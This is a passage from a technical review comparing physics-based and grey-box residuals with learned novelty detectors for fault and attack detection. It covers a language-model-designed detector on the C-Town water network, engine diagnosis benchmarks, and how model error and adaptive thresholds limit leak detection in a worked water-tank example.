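Complete simulations and hand-written residuals both take a lot of expert work. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, gave this work to a language model and tested the result on the same water network in November 2026. They gave the model a description of the plant and a year of normal data, with no examples of attacks. It proposed relations between signals, such as one between a pump's flow, its on-off status and the pressure rise across it, or a balance for a tank.

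Software tools fitted each proposal's coefficients on part of the normal data, then measured how often the relation raised false alarms on another part and how strongly it reacted when they shifted one of the signals. The language model used these results to keep, change or drop the relation. The final detector contains about twenty of these grey-box relations with fixed coefficients and raises an alarm when the largest scaled residual passes a threshold. It runs without the language model.

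With Claude Opus 5.5 as the designer, the detector reached an average F1 of 0.878 on the test attacks. The best of six methods that learned from normal data, principal component analysis, reached 0.504. The two had similar precision, so the gap came from recall, which was 0.874 against 0.349. The learned detectors often flagged the start of an attack and then stopped raising the alarm. In four attacks with altered or replayed readings, none of them kept its alarm on for more than 36 per cent of the time, while the residuals did so for 82 to 99 per cent. Nearly every method easily detected two attacks that openly switched on a reserve pump. The residuals also pointed to the right equipment, since the one that triggered each detection always involved the attacked component.

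Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the gap to what each kind of detector treats as normal variation. In a water network, daily demand and pump switching cause most of the variation, so a detector that learns the main patterns in the data learns those. An alteration that keeps a reading within its usual range is small by comparison. A residual removes the large variation and leaves a quantity that hardly changes in normal operation, so the same alteration stands out. If the town tank's level normally varies by 20 cm either way, a 10 cm jump in the gauge reading is unremarkable, but it is 14 times the residual's usual scatter.

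On the town tank that residual would last for only one minute, because the water balance uses changes in level. The C-Town residuals could stay large for days because the network has other sensors that depend on the level itself. In two of the attacks, the alarm came from relations between a tank's level and the pressures at the valve and pump station connected to it. If the town put a pressure sensor at the base of its tank, a gauge reading 1.2 m too low would imply a pressure about 12 kilopascals below the measured one for as long as the fault lasted. The improvement would come from the added relation between level and pressure, which a data-driven detector with both sensors might also learn.

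### How strong is the comparison?

Principal component analysis and other learned detectors can do far better on this network than the baseline figure of 0.504 suggests. In the 2017 competition, an entry based on principal component analysis reached an F1 of 0.906 on the same test attacks, and two other data-driven entries reached 0.88 and 0.89. All three are slightly above the language model's 0.878. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2017 teams could study a second set of data with some labelled attacks, whereas Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues allowed every method only normal data.

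Part of the gap probably comes from the alarm threshold, which was set by the same rule for every method. Average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was 0.899 for the residuals and 0.713 for principal component analysis. The residuals still score higher, but the gap is half as large as on F1. Their practical advantage may be that they need less tuning, since they gave a usable threshold without any examples of attacks. Even so, the residuals' precision implies roughly 46 hours of false alarms in three months, compared with 5 for the hydraulic simulation.

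One of the learned methods, a recurrent neural network that forecast the next readings from past ones, also produced residuals. Its F1 was only 0.311, lower than that of principal component analysis and even that of a constant alarm. So prediction error alone gave no advantage here, although it did on Acrobot. Which relation the residual tested mattered more. A forecast of all 43 signals includes the uncertain demand as well as the nearly exact relation between two neighbouring pressures, while a well-chosen residual isolates that relation.

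Two further experiments show where the language model's relations came from. When the model had the full description of the plant but could not test its proposals on data, F1 fell by 0.28 with Claude Opus 5.5 and by 0.22 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. Relations that are right in principle were too loose for this network. When the model had the tools but only anonymous signal names and a one-sentence description, F1 was 0.858 with Opus and 0.842 with Sonnet, both higher than the 0.731 that Sonnet reached with the full description. The model could recognise a pump from a pair of signals, one on-off and one continuous, and then look for the related pressures.

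Testing against data therefore contributed more than knowledge of this particular plant, though the model still used general knowledge of how pumps and tanks behave. Another possible explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the language models saw the C-Town data in training, since the data have been public for years. Anonymous names make the network harder to recall but leave the numbers unchanged. A test on an unpublished plant would settle the matter, but Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues used only C-Town.

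### Attack 14

Nearly every method in the 2026 comparison failed on the last attack in the test data. For 30 hours a controller received a wrong level for one tank, which made another tank overflow. The operators received the true level, which stayed within its normal range. The residuals from Claude Opus 5.5 raised an alarm for 19 per cent of the 30 hours, compared with 23 per cent for both principal component analysis and the autoencoder. All of them reacted only around one brief disturbance.

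Of the cases in these studies, this one is closest to a controller failure. Nothing in the plant had broken and the reported readings were accurate, but the commands were wrong. The pumps carried them out and the water balance still held, so there was little discrepancy for the residuals to measure. The novelty detectors failed for a related reason, since the readings looked like those of an ordinary day.

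In four of its five sessions, Opus had also written residuals for the rules that switch the pumps on and off, which might have exposed a pump that ran when it should not. But such rules usually turn a pump on below one level, turn it off above another, and leave it alone in between. A reported level inside that band is consistent with the pump either running or stopped, which is probably why these residuals stayed small. A learned controller has no such written rule to check.

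According to Taormina and colleagues, the hydraulic simulation in the 2017 competition detected attack 14 a few hours after it started, while the entry that forecast tank levels missed it. A full simulation can include the controllers' rules as well as the pipes, so it can predict what the pumps should do as well as how the water should behave. Taormina and colleagues do not say whether this explains the different results.

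For the town tank, engineers could run a similar check by giving the reported readings to a second copy of the network and comparing its command with the one the pump received. Suppose the true level is 3 m but the controller receives 1.8 m and commands 0.30 against a draw of 0.20. The copy receives 3 m and returns 0.20. The commands differ in the first minute, about 17 minutes before the tank overflows, while the water-balance residual stays near zero. But like the bounds that Lan and colleagues compute from the network itself, this check misses a bad rule learned by the network.

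## Do residuals stay quiet when a healthy plant enters a new operating state?

Besides detecting faults that look ordinary, physical models are also claimed to avoid false alarms when a healthy plant does something new. A conservation law holds even at loads nobody has recorded, so the residual should stay small, whereas a novelty detector would be expected to raise an alarm.

If a summer festival raised the town tank's draw to an unusually high 0.40 cubic metres a second for six hours a day and the controller matched it, the residual would stay near zero, provided that the pump still delivered the commanded flow at a speed it rarely runs at. An autoencoder that checks one minute of data at a time could raise 360 false alarms a day, one for each minute of the high draw.

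Few real machines have equations as simple and complete as the tank's, and most published tests use residuals that are at least partly fitted to data.

### An engine in city traffic

The most detailed test uses a four-cylinder petrol engine from Volvo Cars on a test bench. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, called LiU-ICE. Its data are ten signals recorded 20 times a second. Eight come from sensors, such as the one for pressure in the intake manifold, where air enters the cylinders, and two are commands, one for fuel and one for the valve that regulates the turbocharger. In some drives the researchers multiplied one sensor's reading by a constant, making it up to 20 per cent too low or 15 per cent too high. In others they opened a valve to create a leak 4 or 6 mm wide. Every drive follows the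 same 30-minute cycle of urban and motorway driving, and each fault begins after about two minutes. Entrants also received a physical model with 94 equations, but not the values of its coefficients.

The benchmark became part of a competition in 2025. Pill, Jung and colleagues warned entrants in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* that the secret test data might come from other driving cycles, and it did. The winning entry, which Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, used an autoencoder as a novelty detector to find faults and used the engine's physical structure only to locate them. They trained the autoencoder on two healthy drives. A filter declared a fault once the autoencoder had flagged 80 per cent of the samples in the last seven seconds, and it kept the alarm on until the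 end of the drive.

On the supplied drives, the alarm was on for 87 per cent of the time that a fault was present and never came on before a fault. The lack of early alarms is less impressive than it looks, because the healthy samples in the 23 faulty drives all come from the two minutes before the fault. Every drive follows the same cycle, so these samples cover the same two minutes of driving 23 times.

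The secret drives followed a city cycle, with the same sensor faults but no leaks. The detector now raised false alarms on 91.3 per cent of the samples from healthy driving. On drives with a sensor fault, it raised false alarms on 39 per cent of the healthy samples when either of the two pressure sensors was faulty, and on 73 per cent when the air-flow sensor was faulty. The detection rate was 100 per cent.

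The filter strongly affects both extreme figures. Because the alarm never switches off, one unusual stretch of a few seconds near the start of a healthy drive is enough to turn almost the whole drive into a false alarm. The filter also needs at least 5.6 seconds of flagged samples before it reacts, so for the detection rate to be perfect, the alarm was probably already on when most of the faults began. The 100 per cent is therefore little evidence that the autoencoder can recognise a faulty sensor in city traffic.

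The competition's scoring penalized this only lightly. The score is the average of the share of healthy samples without an alarm, the detection rate, and the average probability that the entry assigned to the true fault. Coursey and colleagues scored 71.2 per cent and the runner-up scored 60.5. A detector that always raised an alarm, combined with the winners' method for locating faults, would have scored about 55.

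Coursey and colleagues suggest retraining the autoencoder on the new cycle, but note that the next unfamiliar cycle would cause the same problem. They also suggest letting the detector keep learning during use from data assumed to be healthy. But if a pump wore out slowly, its data would also be assumed healthy, and the detector would learn the wear as normal.

### Residuals on the same engine

The winning entry did contain residuals. Coursey and colleagues used structural analysis of the 94 equations to find small groups of signals linked by the physics, and trained four small neural networks, each to predict one signal from others in its group. A classifier used the four prediction errors to name the fault. The average probability it gave the true sensor fault was 77.6 per cent on the supplied drives and 66.2 per cent in the city, a much smaller drop than the autoencoder's. But the classifier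 only had to choose between faults after an alarm. Coursey and colleagues do not report how large the four errors were in healthy city traffic, which would have been the direct comparison.

The closest substitute is an earlier competition on the same engine, in 2024, whose six entries Jung and colleagues compared. The results can be used to compare the methods with each other, but not with the 91.3 per cent from city driving, because all the drives followed the standard cycle.

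| What the 2024 entry worked from | False alarms | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals from neuro-fuzzy models (neural networks combined with if-then rules) | 0.1% | 97.2% |
| Coefficients of four engine equations, re-estimated continuously | 0.0% | 83.1% |
| Thirteen residuals, nearly all from small neural networks | 7.8% | 87.3% |
| Distribution of the signals over short windows | 41.6% | 84.5% |
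| Variational autoencoder (one that encodes each input as a probability distribution), with classifiers | 63.8% | 78.6% |
| Neural network trained to classify the signals | 69.5% | 87.4% |

The three entries that first reduced the signals to residuals or coefficients had far fewer false alarms than the three that worked on the signals directly, at similar detection rates. Jung and colleagues think weather caused the false alarms. An engine's behaviour depends on the pressure and temperature of the surrounding air, which differed between drives, and the training set had only one fully healthy drive. The variational autoencoder's results fit this explanation, since on most drives it flagged either nearly all of the healthy samples or almost none, as expected if the cause stayed the same throughout a drive.

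A plant can enter a new operating state without a change in load. Here the driving was identical and the plant was healthy, but the air was different. Although the entry with the most false alarms had left out the signals most exposed to the weather, the weather still affects the remaining signals.

The table is stronger evidence for residuals in general than for physics-based ones. The entry with continuously re-estimated coefficients, a grey-box form of parameter estimation, is the closest to a physical model because its designers chose most of the terms from published engine equations. The neuro-fuzzy entry used hardly any physics and had the highest detection rate. The designer of the thirteen residuals first tried to derive them from the physical structure but gave up because feedback loops in the engine made every partial model sensitive to every fault. Jung and colleagues conclude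 that the entries made limited use of the supplied model. The three entries with many false alarms were not pure novelty detectors, because they had also learned from labelled faults.

### Operating conditions as inputs

A residual can be robust to new conditions because the model takes those conditions as inputs. If the draw is an input to the water balance, an unusual draw changes the prediction along with the reading. An autoencoder has to reproduce the draw as well, so an unusual draw adds to its error. Researchers have tested this difference on simulated jet engines.

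Hsu, Frusque and Fink (2023) compared autoencoders with models that predict sensor readings from operating conditions in *A Comparison of Residual-based Methods on Fault Detection*. They trained both on healthy data from C-MAPSS, a widely used turbofan engine simulation, and tested them on three types of fault. Both detected faults after about 20 flight cycles on average and had few false alarms. The models with conditions as inputs made it easier to tell which component had failed, but did not detect faults better. This result counts against a general advantage for residuals. Perhaps the healthy data already covered most of the test conditions, so neither method had to handle new ones.

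*Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019) found that detectors given residuals from an engine performance model reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, while autoencoders given the raw monitoring data did poorly. The paper suggests that widely varying operating conditions may explain the difference. Accuracy fell as noise increased, and it depended on how well the performance model was calibrated.

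The two methods can also work together. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) first uses regression to remove the effect of the operating conditions from each reading, then gives the remainder to an autoencoder. It reports high recall with few spurious alerts. The regression step in effect computes a residual, so the autoencoder doesn't have to learn which altitudes and throttle settings are normal.

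Regression does not always fully remove that effect. *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) used residuals to estimate wear in simulated turbofans and found that the residuals still varied with operating conditions, which made the estimates noisy. If the same happened on the tank, a healthy plant could produce small residuals at night and larger ones at midday, and a threshold set from the night data would give false alarms every day.

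### Fitted residuals far from their data

A residual from a fitted model, like an autoencoder, can fail in a new operating state because the model has no training data there. Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, measured this effect on a 12-litre diesel engine, using 217 steady operating points at 21 engine speeds. They fitted regressions to healthy data to predict each sensor's reading from the speed, the torque and the other sensors. When the test points came from speeds that were also in the training data, 8.7 per cent of healthy points raised an alarm. This rose to 20.7 per cent when they left three speeds at a time out of training and tested on those.

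They then divided each error by a measure of how much a set of regression trees disagreed at that point, so that errors counted less where the data were thin. This greatly reduced the two false alarm rates, to 1.4 and 3.7 per cent, but a new speed still made false alarms about two and a half times as frequent.

The failures were also more uneven than the average suggests. In the main experiment, Dahiya and Gupta diagnosed faults from groups of 20 operating points. Of 2,520 healthy groups, 169 received a false diagnosis, all from one set of held-out speeds: 550, 1,200 and 1,400 revolutions per minute. With that set held out, one random seed gave false diagnoses for 90 of 120 healthy groups, another for 79 and a third for none. The models had to extrapolate below their data to reach 550, the engine's lowest speed, which may explain the failure. But another held-out set included the highest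 speed and produced no false diagnoses.

A possible remedy is to withhold the verdict in unfamiliar states. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) does this by training an ensemble of neural networks for each residual, with each network arranged to follow the physical structure of the plant. Jung's *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) had already shown that networks structured this way can reproduce the dynamics of an engine and detect several types of fault. If the ensemble's predictions differ strongly, the verdict is "out of range" instead of fault or no fault. The method also widens the alarm threshold where the networks predict noisy readings.

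One test simulated two connected water tanks. Each residual covers only part of the plant, so a fault elsewhere can push a healthy part into a state that was not in the training data. For example, a blocked pipe between the tanks leaves the lower tank unusually empty but otherwise sound. With a fixed threshold, residuals raised an alarm on 14.1 per cent of the samples in which the fault lay outside their part of the plant. The variable threshold reduced this to 9.1 per cent, and the out-of-range verdict to 2.2 per cent. But the out-of-range verdict also raised the share of samples on which residuals missed faults they should have detected, from 23 to 44 per cent, because many faults also move the plant into unfamiliar states.

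On the LiU-ICE engine, the two measures together cut the probability of a false alarm from 2.5 to 0.5 per cent, but missed detections rose from 34.6 to 38.4 per cent. The variable threshold alone produced nearly all of the reduction in false alarms.

Withholding the verdict is a particular problem with a learned controller, because the states in which the ensemble disagrees are likely to be rare or absent in the controller's training, and its commands are least reliable there. On the night of the fire, for example, the verdict would probably be "out of range" until the draw fell again. The water balance would still provide a usable residual, so it would reveal a pump that fell well short of its command.

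Physical structure alone does not give a network this ability. In the two-tank test, a blockage after the lower tank kept setting off a residual that should not have responded to it. Mohammadi and colleagues found that the network had learned a correlation between signals instead of the true dynamics. The same could happen with the town tank. In its healthy records, the command follows the draw closely and the level hardly changes, so a network could fit the records well by predicting a constant level. If the operators then cleaned the tank and refilled it with a command of 0.30 against a draw of 0.20, the level would rise by 60 mm a minute. The network's residual would be +60 mm a minute on a healthy plant, while the residual from the water balance would stay near zero.

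### With a learned controller running the plant

None of these studies compares a fully physical residual with a novelty detector on the same new but healthy states while a learned controller runs the plant, which is the test that would settle the question. On the LiU-ICE engine, entrants had no coefficients for the physical model, and none compared a novelty detector with a complete physical model. *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* compares residuals from a performance model with autoencoders on raw data, but it has no learned controller.

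The controller partly determines which states the plant enters. Suppose engineers retrain the tank's network to save money, and it now lets the level fall to 1.5 metres in the evening and refills the tank at night, when electricity is cheap. The tank is healthy and the new policy is sensible, but a novelty detector fitted to the old policy would raise false alarms for much of every night until somebody refitted it. The water balance would need no change, because it doesn't depend on the controller's policy.

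Ignoring the novelty detector's alarms whenever the residual is small would remove the festival's 360 false alarms a day, but it would also silence the detector on the night of the fire, while the tank emptied. A test with only good commands would make this rule look like a clear improvement, so the test must include good and bad commands in the same unfamiliar states. It must also count an alarm as correct only if the plant went on to break a limit or miss its task.

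## How does error in the plant model limit detection?

For the town tank, a sum of one-minute residuals revealed a leak of 0.01 cubic metres a second in about four minutes. That calculation assumed exact flow readings and a pump that delivers what the controller commands. Real meters and pumps are slightly off, often in the same direction for months, and this error changes the residual just as a small fault does. Merrill's NASA survey *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines* (1988) treated the model accuracy needed to detect an engine's sensor failures as a fundamental question.

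### Noise, model error and fault

Every residual has three parts:

residual = noise + model error + fault

Suppose the real plant has the matrices A + ΔA and B + ΔB, while the observer uses A and B. The estimation error then follows

e(k+1) = (A − K C) e(k) + ΔA x(k) + ΔB u(k) + (F − K G) f(k) + w(k) − K v(k)

With an exact model the command cancels out of the residual, but here the term ΔB u remains. For example, if the pump delivers 1 per cent less than commanded, a command of 0.25 shifts the tank's residual by −1.5 mm. The shift is the same whether 0.25 was a good command or a bad one, so the residual still isn't a check on the controller.

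Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, group noise and unmodelled effects together as "model mismatch", which is convenient for designing filters. It is better to keep them separate when working out how long to wait for a detection. Gauge errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so their effect on an estimate of the tank's rate of loss shrinks as readings accumulate. More readings do not help with a meter that reads 2 per cent low, because it will probably read 2 per cent low tomorrow too.

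### A flow meter that may be 2 per cent off

Suppose the manufacturer guarantees the outflow meter only to within 2 per cent. At a draw of 0.20 cubic metres a second, the error can be as large as 0.004 cubic metres a second, or 2.4 mm a minute, which is too small to distinguish from the scatter in a single residual. But over N minutes the shift adds up to as much as 2.4N mm, while the gauge noise in the sum stays at 7.1 mm. With the old threshold of 21.2 mm, a healthy tank could raise an alarm after nine minutes. If the operators reset the sum, the next alarm would come about nine minutes later, and this would repeat until somebody recalibrated the meter.

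To avoid these false alarms, the engineers have to raise the threshold to

J(N) = 21.2 + 2.4N millimetres.

The leak of 0.01 lowers the level by 6 mm a minute more than the balance predicts. How soon the sum crosses the threshold depends on the meter's true error, which is unknown. If the meter is exact, the sum grows 3.6 mm a minute faster than the threshold and crosses it after 6 minutes. If the meter reads 2 per cent low, its error looks like extra leakage and the alarm comes after 4 minutes. If it reads 2 per cent high, its error hides part of the leak, so the sum grows by only 3.6 mm a minute while the threshold grows by 2.4 mm, and the alarm takes 18 minutes. These are average times, and in the slowest case gauge noise can easily shift the alarm by six minutes either way.

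A leak of 0.008 cubic metres a second adds 4.8 mm a minute to the sum, but if the meter reads 2 per cent high, the sum grows by only 2.4 mm a minute. The threshold grows at the same rate, so the sum never reaches it. For leaks below 0.008, or about 690 cubic metres a day, waiting longer does not guarantee detection. A smaller leak may still raise an alarm if the meter happens to read low, but the town can't count on that.

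Model error counts twice because it can hide the fault and the threshold must allow for it. Keliris, Polycarpou and Parisini, in *An Integrated Learning and Filtering Approach for Fault Diagnosis* (2016), prove the same factor of two for a class of nonlinear plants. Their method is guaranteed to detect a fault once its filtered effect exceeds twice the threshold. The threshold also covers the worst possible noise, so noise counts twice as well. They note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also detect many smaller faults.

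The table gives the smallest leak, in cubic metres a second, that crosses the threshold on average whatever the meter's error.

| Wait | Exact meter | Meter within 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| 5 minutes | 0.0071 | 0.015 |
| 18 minutes | 0.0020 | 0.010 |
| 1 hour | 0.0006 | 0.0086 |
| 1 day | 0.00002 | 0.0080 |

Gauge noise sets the detection limit in the first minute, when the meter hardly matters. After an hour the meter sets the limit, and waiting a whole day barely lowers it. A CUSUM test has the same limit, because the amount it subtracts each minute must exceed 2.4 mm.

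Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock (1988), in *Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection*, worked out the general version, an inequality they called the threshold selector. Its solution gives the set of sensor failures that a detector can find. The best threshold depends on the bound on the model error, the noise, the speed of the filter, and the kinds of command and failure that engineers expect. Emami-Naeini and colleagues applied the threshold selector to a model of a turbofan engine and reported improvements on earlier studies.

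### Thresholds that follow the load

The meter's error is 2 per cent of whatever the town draws, so a single allowance is too large at some hours and too small at others. An adaptive threshold changes with the plant's inputs. If a model's relative error never exceeds δ, then the error's effect on the residual never exceeds δ times the effect of the input itself, and engineers can compute this bound while the plant runs. Clark proposed an empirical rule of this kind in 1989. For the tank, with the draw d(k) in cubic metres a second, the threshold in millimetres is

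J(N) = 21.2 + 12 × (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(N)).

At night, when the town draws 0.1, the smallest leak the sum is guaranteed to detect falls to 0.004. At a draw of 0.3 it rises to 0.012. A fixed allowance would have to be 3.6 mm a minute to cover the highest ordinary draw, so its limit at night would be 0.008. The adaptive threshold is therefore twice as sensitive at night, without raising more false alarms.

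NASA engineers first gave their sensor-failure detector for the F100 jet engine a fixed threshold. It had to be high enough to tolerate model errors during rapid power changes, which made it much too high for steady running. They then made the threshold rise whenever a variable inside the control system indicated a transient, which allowed them to cut its steady-state component to 40 per cent of the original value.

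An adaptive threshold doesn't improve the model, though. It only shifts the detector's insensitivity to the times when the model is least accurate. On the night of the fire, with a draw of 0.5, the allowance is 6 mm a minute, so a leak below 0.02 may not raise an alarm.

If the threshold rises with the command, to allow for error in the pump's delivery, a learned controller that sends needlessly large commands will make leaks harder to detect. Basing the threshold on the metered draw is safer, because the town, not the controller, determines the draw.

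### Cancelling an error completely

Engineers can sometimes avoid an inaccurate equation. Merrill describes a method that ranks parity relations from most to least reliable, given the uncertainty in the model, and adds the less reliable ones only to cover failures that the others miss. Suppose the town installs a second meter on the pump's outlet, also accurate to 2 per cent, and the pump's delivery may differ from the command by 5 per cent. At a flow of 0.20, a balance between the two meters can be wrong by 4.8 mm a minute, while a balance that uses the command instead of the new meter can be wrong by 8.4 mm a minute. The two-meter balance is better for detecting leaks, but it does not respond to a worn pump, so the town would also compare the command with the new meter.

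An unknown-input observer goes further and removes a disturbance from the residual whatever its size. It requires only the disturbance's direction, meaning the matrix E that determines which states it pushes and in what proportion. Without noise, the plant is

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E d(k) + F f(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

where d is the unknown disturbance. The engineer looks for a matrix H such that T = I − H C satisfies T E = 0. Multiplying the state equation by T gives

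T x(k+1) = T A x(k) + T B u(k) + T F f(k)

and d is gone. The observer estimates T x from this equation and then adds H y, which equals H C x, to recover the whole state.

This is possible only if C E has the same rank as E, which means the sensors must respond separately to each disturbance. An observer therefore can't cancel more independent disturbances than the plant has independent sensors. The remaining dynamics must also be stable, or the engineer must be able to stabilize them.

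The drawback is that if a fault pushes the states in the same direction as the disturbance, T F is also zero, and the fault term T F f drops out of the residual.

The tank is the extreme case, because an error in the metered outflow and a leak both act as an outflow that the balance leaves out, and so have the same direction. With one state and one gauge, C is 1 and E is 0.6, so H must be 1 and T is zero. The observer cancels everything along with the meter's error, and its residual is always zero. With the second flow meter, there is one residual left, the command minus the metered inflow, which responds to a worn pump but not to a leak of any size.

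### Filtering what cannot be cancelled

When exact cancellation is impossible or would remove too many faults, engineers look for a compromise. H-infinity design measures a disturbance by the largest factor by which the filter can amplify it at any frequency, a number that engineers call the H-infinity norm. The filter should keep this number small and still amplify faults as much as possible, so a common aim is to minimise

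largest gain from disturbances to the residual ÷ smallest gain from faults to the residual.

The gain K of the tank's observer sets the trade-off between sensitivity to leaks and sensitivity to gauge noise. With K = 1, the filter multiplies a steady leak by 1 and the fastest gauge noise, which changes sign every minute, by 2. With K = 0.2, it multiplies them by 5 and 1.1. This makes the leak-to-noise ratio nine times larger, but the residual takes about ten minutes to reach nine tenths of its final size.

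Changing K does not help distinguish a steady leak from a steady meter error, because both reach the residual along the same path. Setting K = 0.2 multiplies both by five, and the leak of 0.01 remains 2.5 times as large as the worst meter error whatever the value of K. A filter can separate a fault from a disturbance only if they differ in direction or in how fast they change. Designers therefore often limit the calculation to a range of frequencies, which can separate a sudden pipe burst from a meter error that rises and falls slowly with daily demand.

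Sheikhi and colleagues review a design that replaces the theoretical error bound with healthy data. Engineers record the difference between the real plant, or a detailed simulation of it, and the simple model under the same inputs. They then choose the filter weights N that solve

minimise ‖r_MM‖² subject to N H = 0 and ‖N F‖∞ ≥ 1

where r_MM is the part of the residual that the recorded mismatch causes. In this notation, H contains the effects of the unknown states and disturbances and F those of the fault. The first condition cancels the unknowns, and the second stops the filter from removing the fault as well. With several recordings, the engineer can minimise either the average mismatch or the worst one. The problem reduces to a series of quadratic programs, a standard type that commercial software solves quickly.

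The second condition only requires the fault to affect the residual at some point, not to keep affecting it. Suppose the healthy record comes from a meter that reads 2 per cent low, so the tank's residuals average −2.4 mm. A filter that subtracts the mean of the past hour's residuals removes this offset and adds almost no noise, so it would score well. A sudden leak of 0.01 would still push the sum past 21.2 mm within about four minutes. But the leak's effect on each new residual would fade to nothing over an hour, and a leak that grew slowly enough might never raise an alarm.

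### Correcting the model with data

Subtracting an average is the simplest grey-box correction. In a study that Merrill summarises, Leininger showed that model error produces a bias in the residuals. He altered the dynamics of a simulated jet engine by up to 10 per cent, then identified the resulting bias with a standard statistical test and removed it.

For the tank, the better correction is to fit a coefficient for the outflow meter. Over a healthy hour at a draw of 0.20, the meter's error accumulates for 60 minutes while the gauge noise in the sum stays at 7.1 mm, so the engineers can estimate the error to within about 0.35 mm a minute, or 0.3 per cent of the draw. With this correction, the smallest leak that is sure to raise an alarm falls from 0.008 to about 0.0012.

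All of this assumes that the tank was not leaking during that hour. If it was already losing 0.004, the fit would attribute the loss to a meter that reads 2 per cent low, which is a plausible error. The mistake would show up only when the draw changed, because the meter's error grows with the draw and the leak does not. The engineers would therefore need to fit the coefficient over a full day of varying demand.

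Sometimes the equations lack a whole term, such as friction. Keliris and colleagues represent the missing term as an unknown function of the state and command, and learn it with a network that sums many smooth basis functions. Learning stops at a fixed time, after which the threshold has to cover only the error that the network failed to learn. The method gains whenever this remaining error is smaller than the original error. After an alarm, learning resumes to estimate the fault, and the network then learns the model error and the fault together. The promise of no false alarms assumes that no fault was present during the first learning period and that the bound on the remaining error holds for every state and command in the operating region.

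A fitted correction can also amplify the error that remains. One of Jung's neural residuals for two connected tanks would not train satisfactorily until he fed back 1 per cent of the prediction error at each step. With such weak feedback, a constant mismatch between model and plant accumulates over time to 100 times its one-step size. This helps detect a leak, but it amplifies any steady error in the fitted network equally.

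A correction that keeps adapting as meters age can also hide a slowly growing leak. Suppose the correction follows the residual with a time constant of one day, and a leak grows by 0.0001 cubic metres a second each day. The correction lags about a day behind, so the corrected residual settles at −0.06 mm a minute, a fortieth of what a 2 per cent meter error would cause. It is still at that level after 100 days, when the town is losing 860 cubic metres a day.

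Limiting the total correction restores some protection. The manufacturer promised that the meter would be accurate to within 2 per cent, so a larger correction should raise an alarm. If the meter was exact at the start, the alarm comes after about 40 days. If it read 2 per cent high, the correction has to move from one limit to the other, which takes about 80 days. By then the leak has reached 0.008, the same detection limit as with no correction. Freezing the correction after the healthy hour would reveal the leak within about 12 days, but it would also raise an alarm once the meter had drifted by a fraction of a per cent.

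### Residuals from little data

Each of these corrections needs healthy data, and a new plant has little. Recent methods make more use of the data available. For example, *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) needs no records of real faults. It adds artificial fault signals to healthy sensor readings and trains one recurrent network for each sensor to return the added signal, or zero if there is none. But this works most naturally for sensors, where a fault simply changes the reading. A leak changes how the plant evolves, so adding one to a log requires a plant model, and the log would still lack the controller's response to the leak.

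Training data can also come from a detailed simulation. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) trains a recurrent network on healthy data from a digital twin, a simulation built to match a particular aircraft. A network that predicts only one step ahead can do well by copying the last reading, so the method trains it to predict several steps at once. It then divides each residual by its healthy scatter, or by 1 per cent of the sensor's range if that is larger. For the tank's 4-metre gauge, this minimum would be 40 mm, and a 3σ threshold would be 120 mm. The pump at half strength gives a residual of −75 mm after one minute, which would not reach the threshold. The method also subtracts the mean residual from before the fault. Researchers can do this because they know when they injected the fault, but an operator doesn't know which data came before it.

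A physical model can reduce the data needed, because data then have to supply only the thresholds. Pesola, Kolcio and colleagues tested this in *A Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Framework for Automated Spacecraft Fault Detection* (2023), using hardware that imitates a spacecraft's attitude control. They had 29 runs, 15 of them with injected faults, and trained on a single faulty run. They used an algorithm to discard outliers from that run's residuals and set the thresholds from the spread of the remaining values. These thresholds performed better than ones experts had tuned by hand. However, all the runs came from the same test campaign, so the result is little evidence that one run is enough for a spacecraft that later does something different.

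### Where the normal data end

Plant-model error limits detection most in a new operating state. Engineers usually have only one large record of normal operation, and they use it to train the learned controller, fit the plant model's coefficients and set the residual thresholds. Khorasgani, Farahat and colleagues, in *A Framework for Unifying Model-based and Data-driven Fault Diagnosis* (2018), point out that such data rarely cover every operating mode, and that incomplete models can increase both false alarms and missed faults.

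Suppose a healthy pump delivers 5 per cent less than commanded when the command exceeds 0.3 cubic metres a second. The tank's records contain no command above 0.3, so neither the fitted coefficients nor the thresholds allow for this shortfall. On the night of the fire, a good controller commands 0.5 and the pump delivers 0.475. The residual is −15 mm a minute, and the sum crosses the calibrated threshold within two minutes, raising a false alarm. If a bad controller instead commands 0.3, where the model is accurate, the residual stays near zero and the check raises no alarm while the tank empties.

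If the engineers instead allow for a 5 per cent error above 0.3, the false alarm disappears. But then the pump could fall short by nearly another 0.05, or 10 per cent of its command, without necessarily raising an alarm. That shortfall is about forty times the smallest leak that the calibrated balance is sure to detect on an ordinary day.

More sophisticated filters have the same limitation. Sheikhi and colleagues note that the performance of their data-based design depends on how closely the recorded model error resembles the error in service. Statistical guarantees for unrecorded conditions generally assume that those conditions come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The error can also change form, as when gas enters a pipeline whose model assumes pure liquid.

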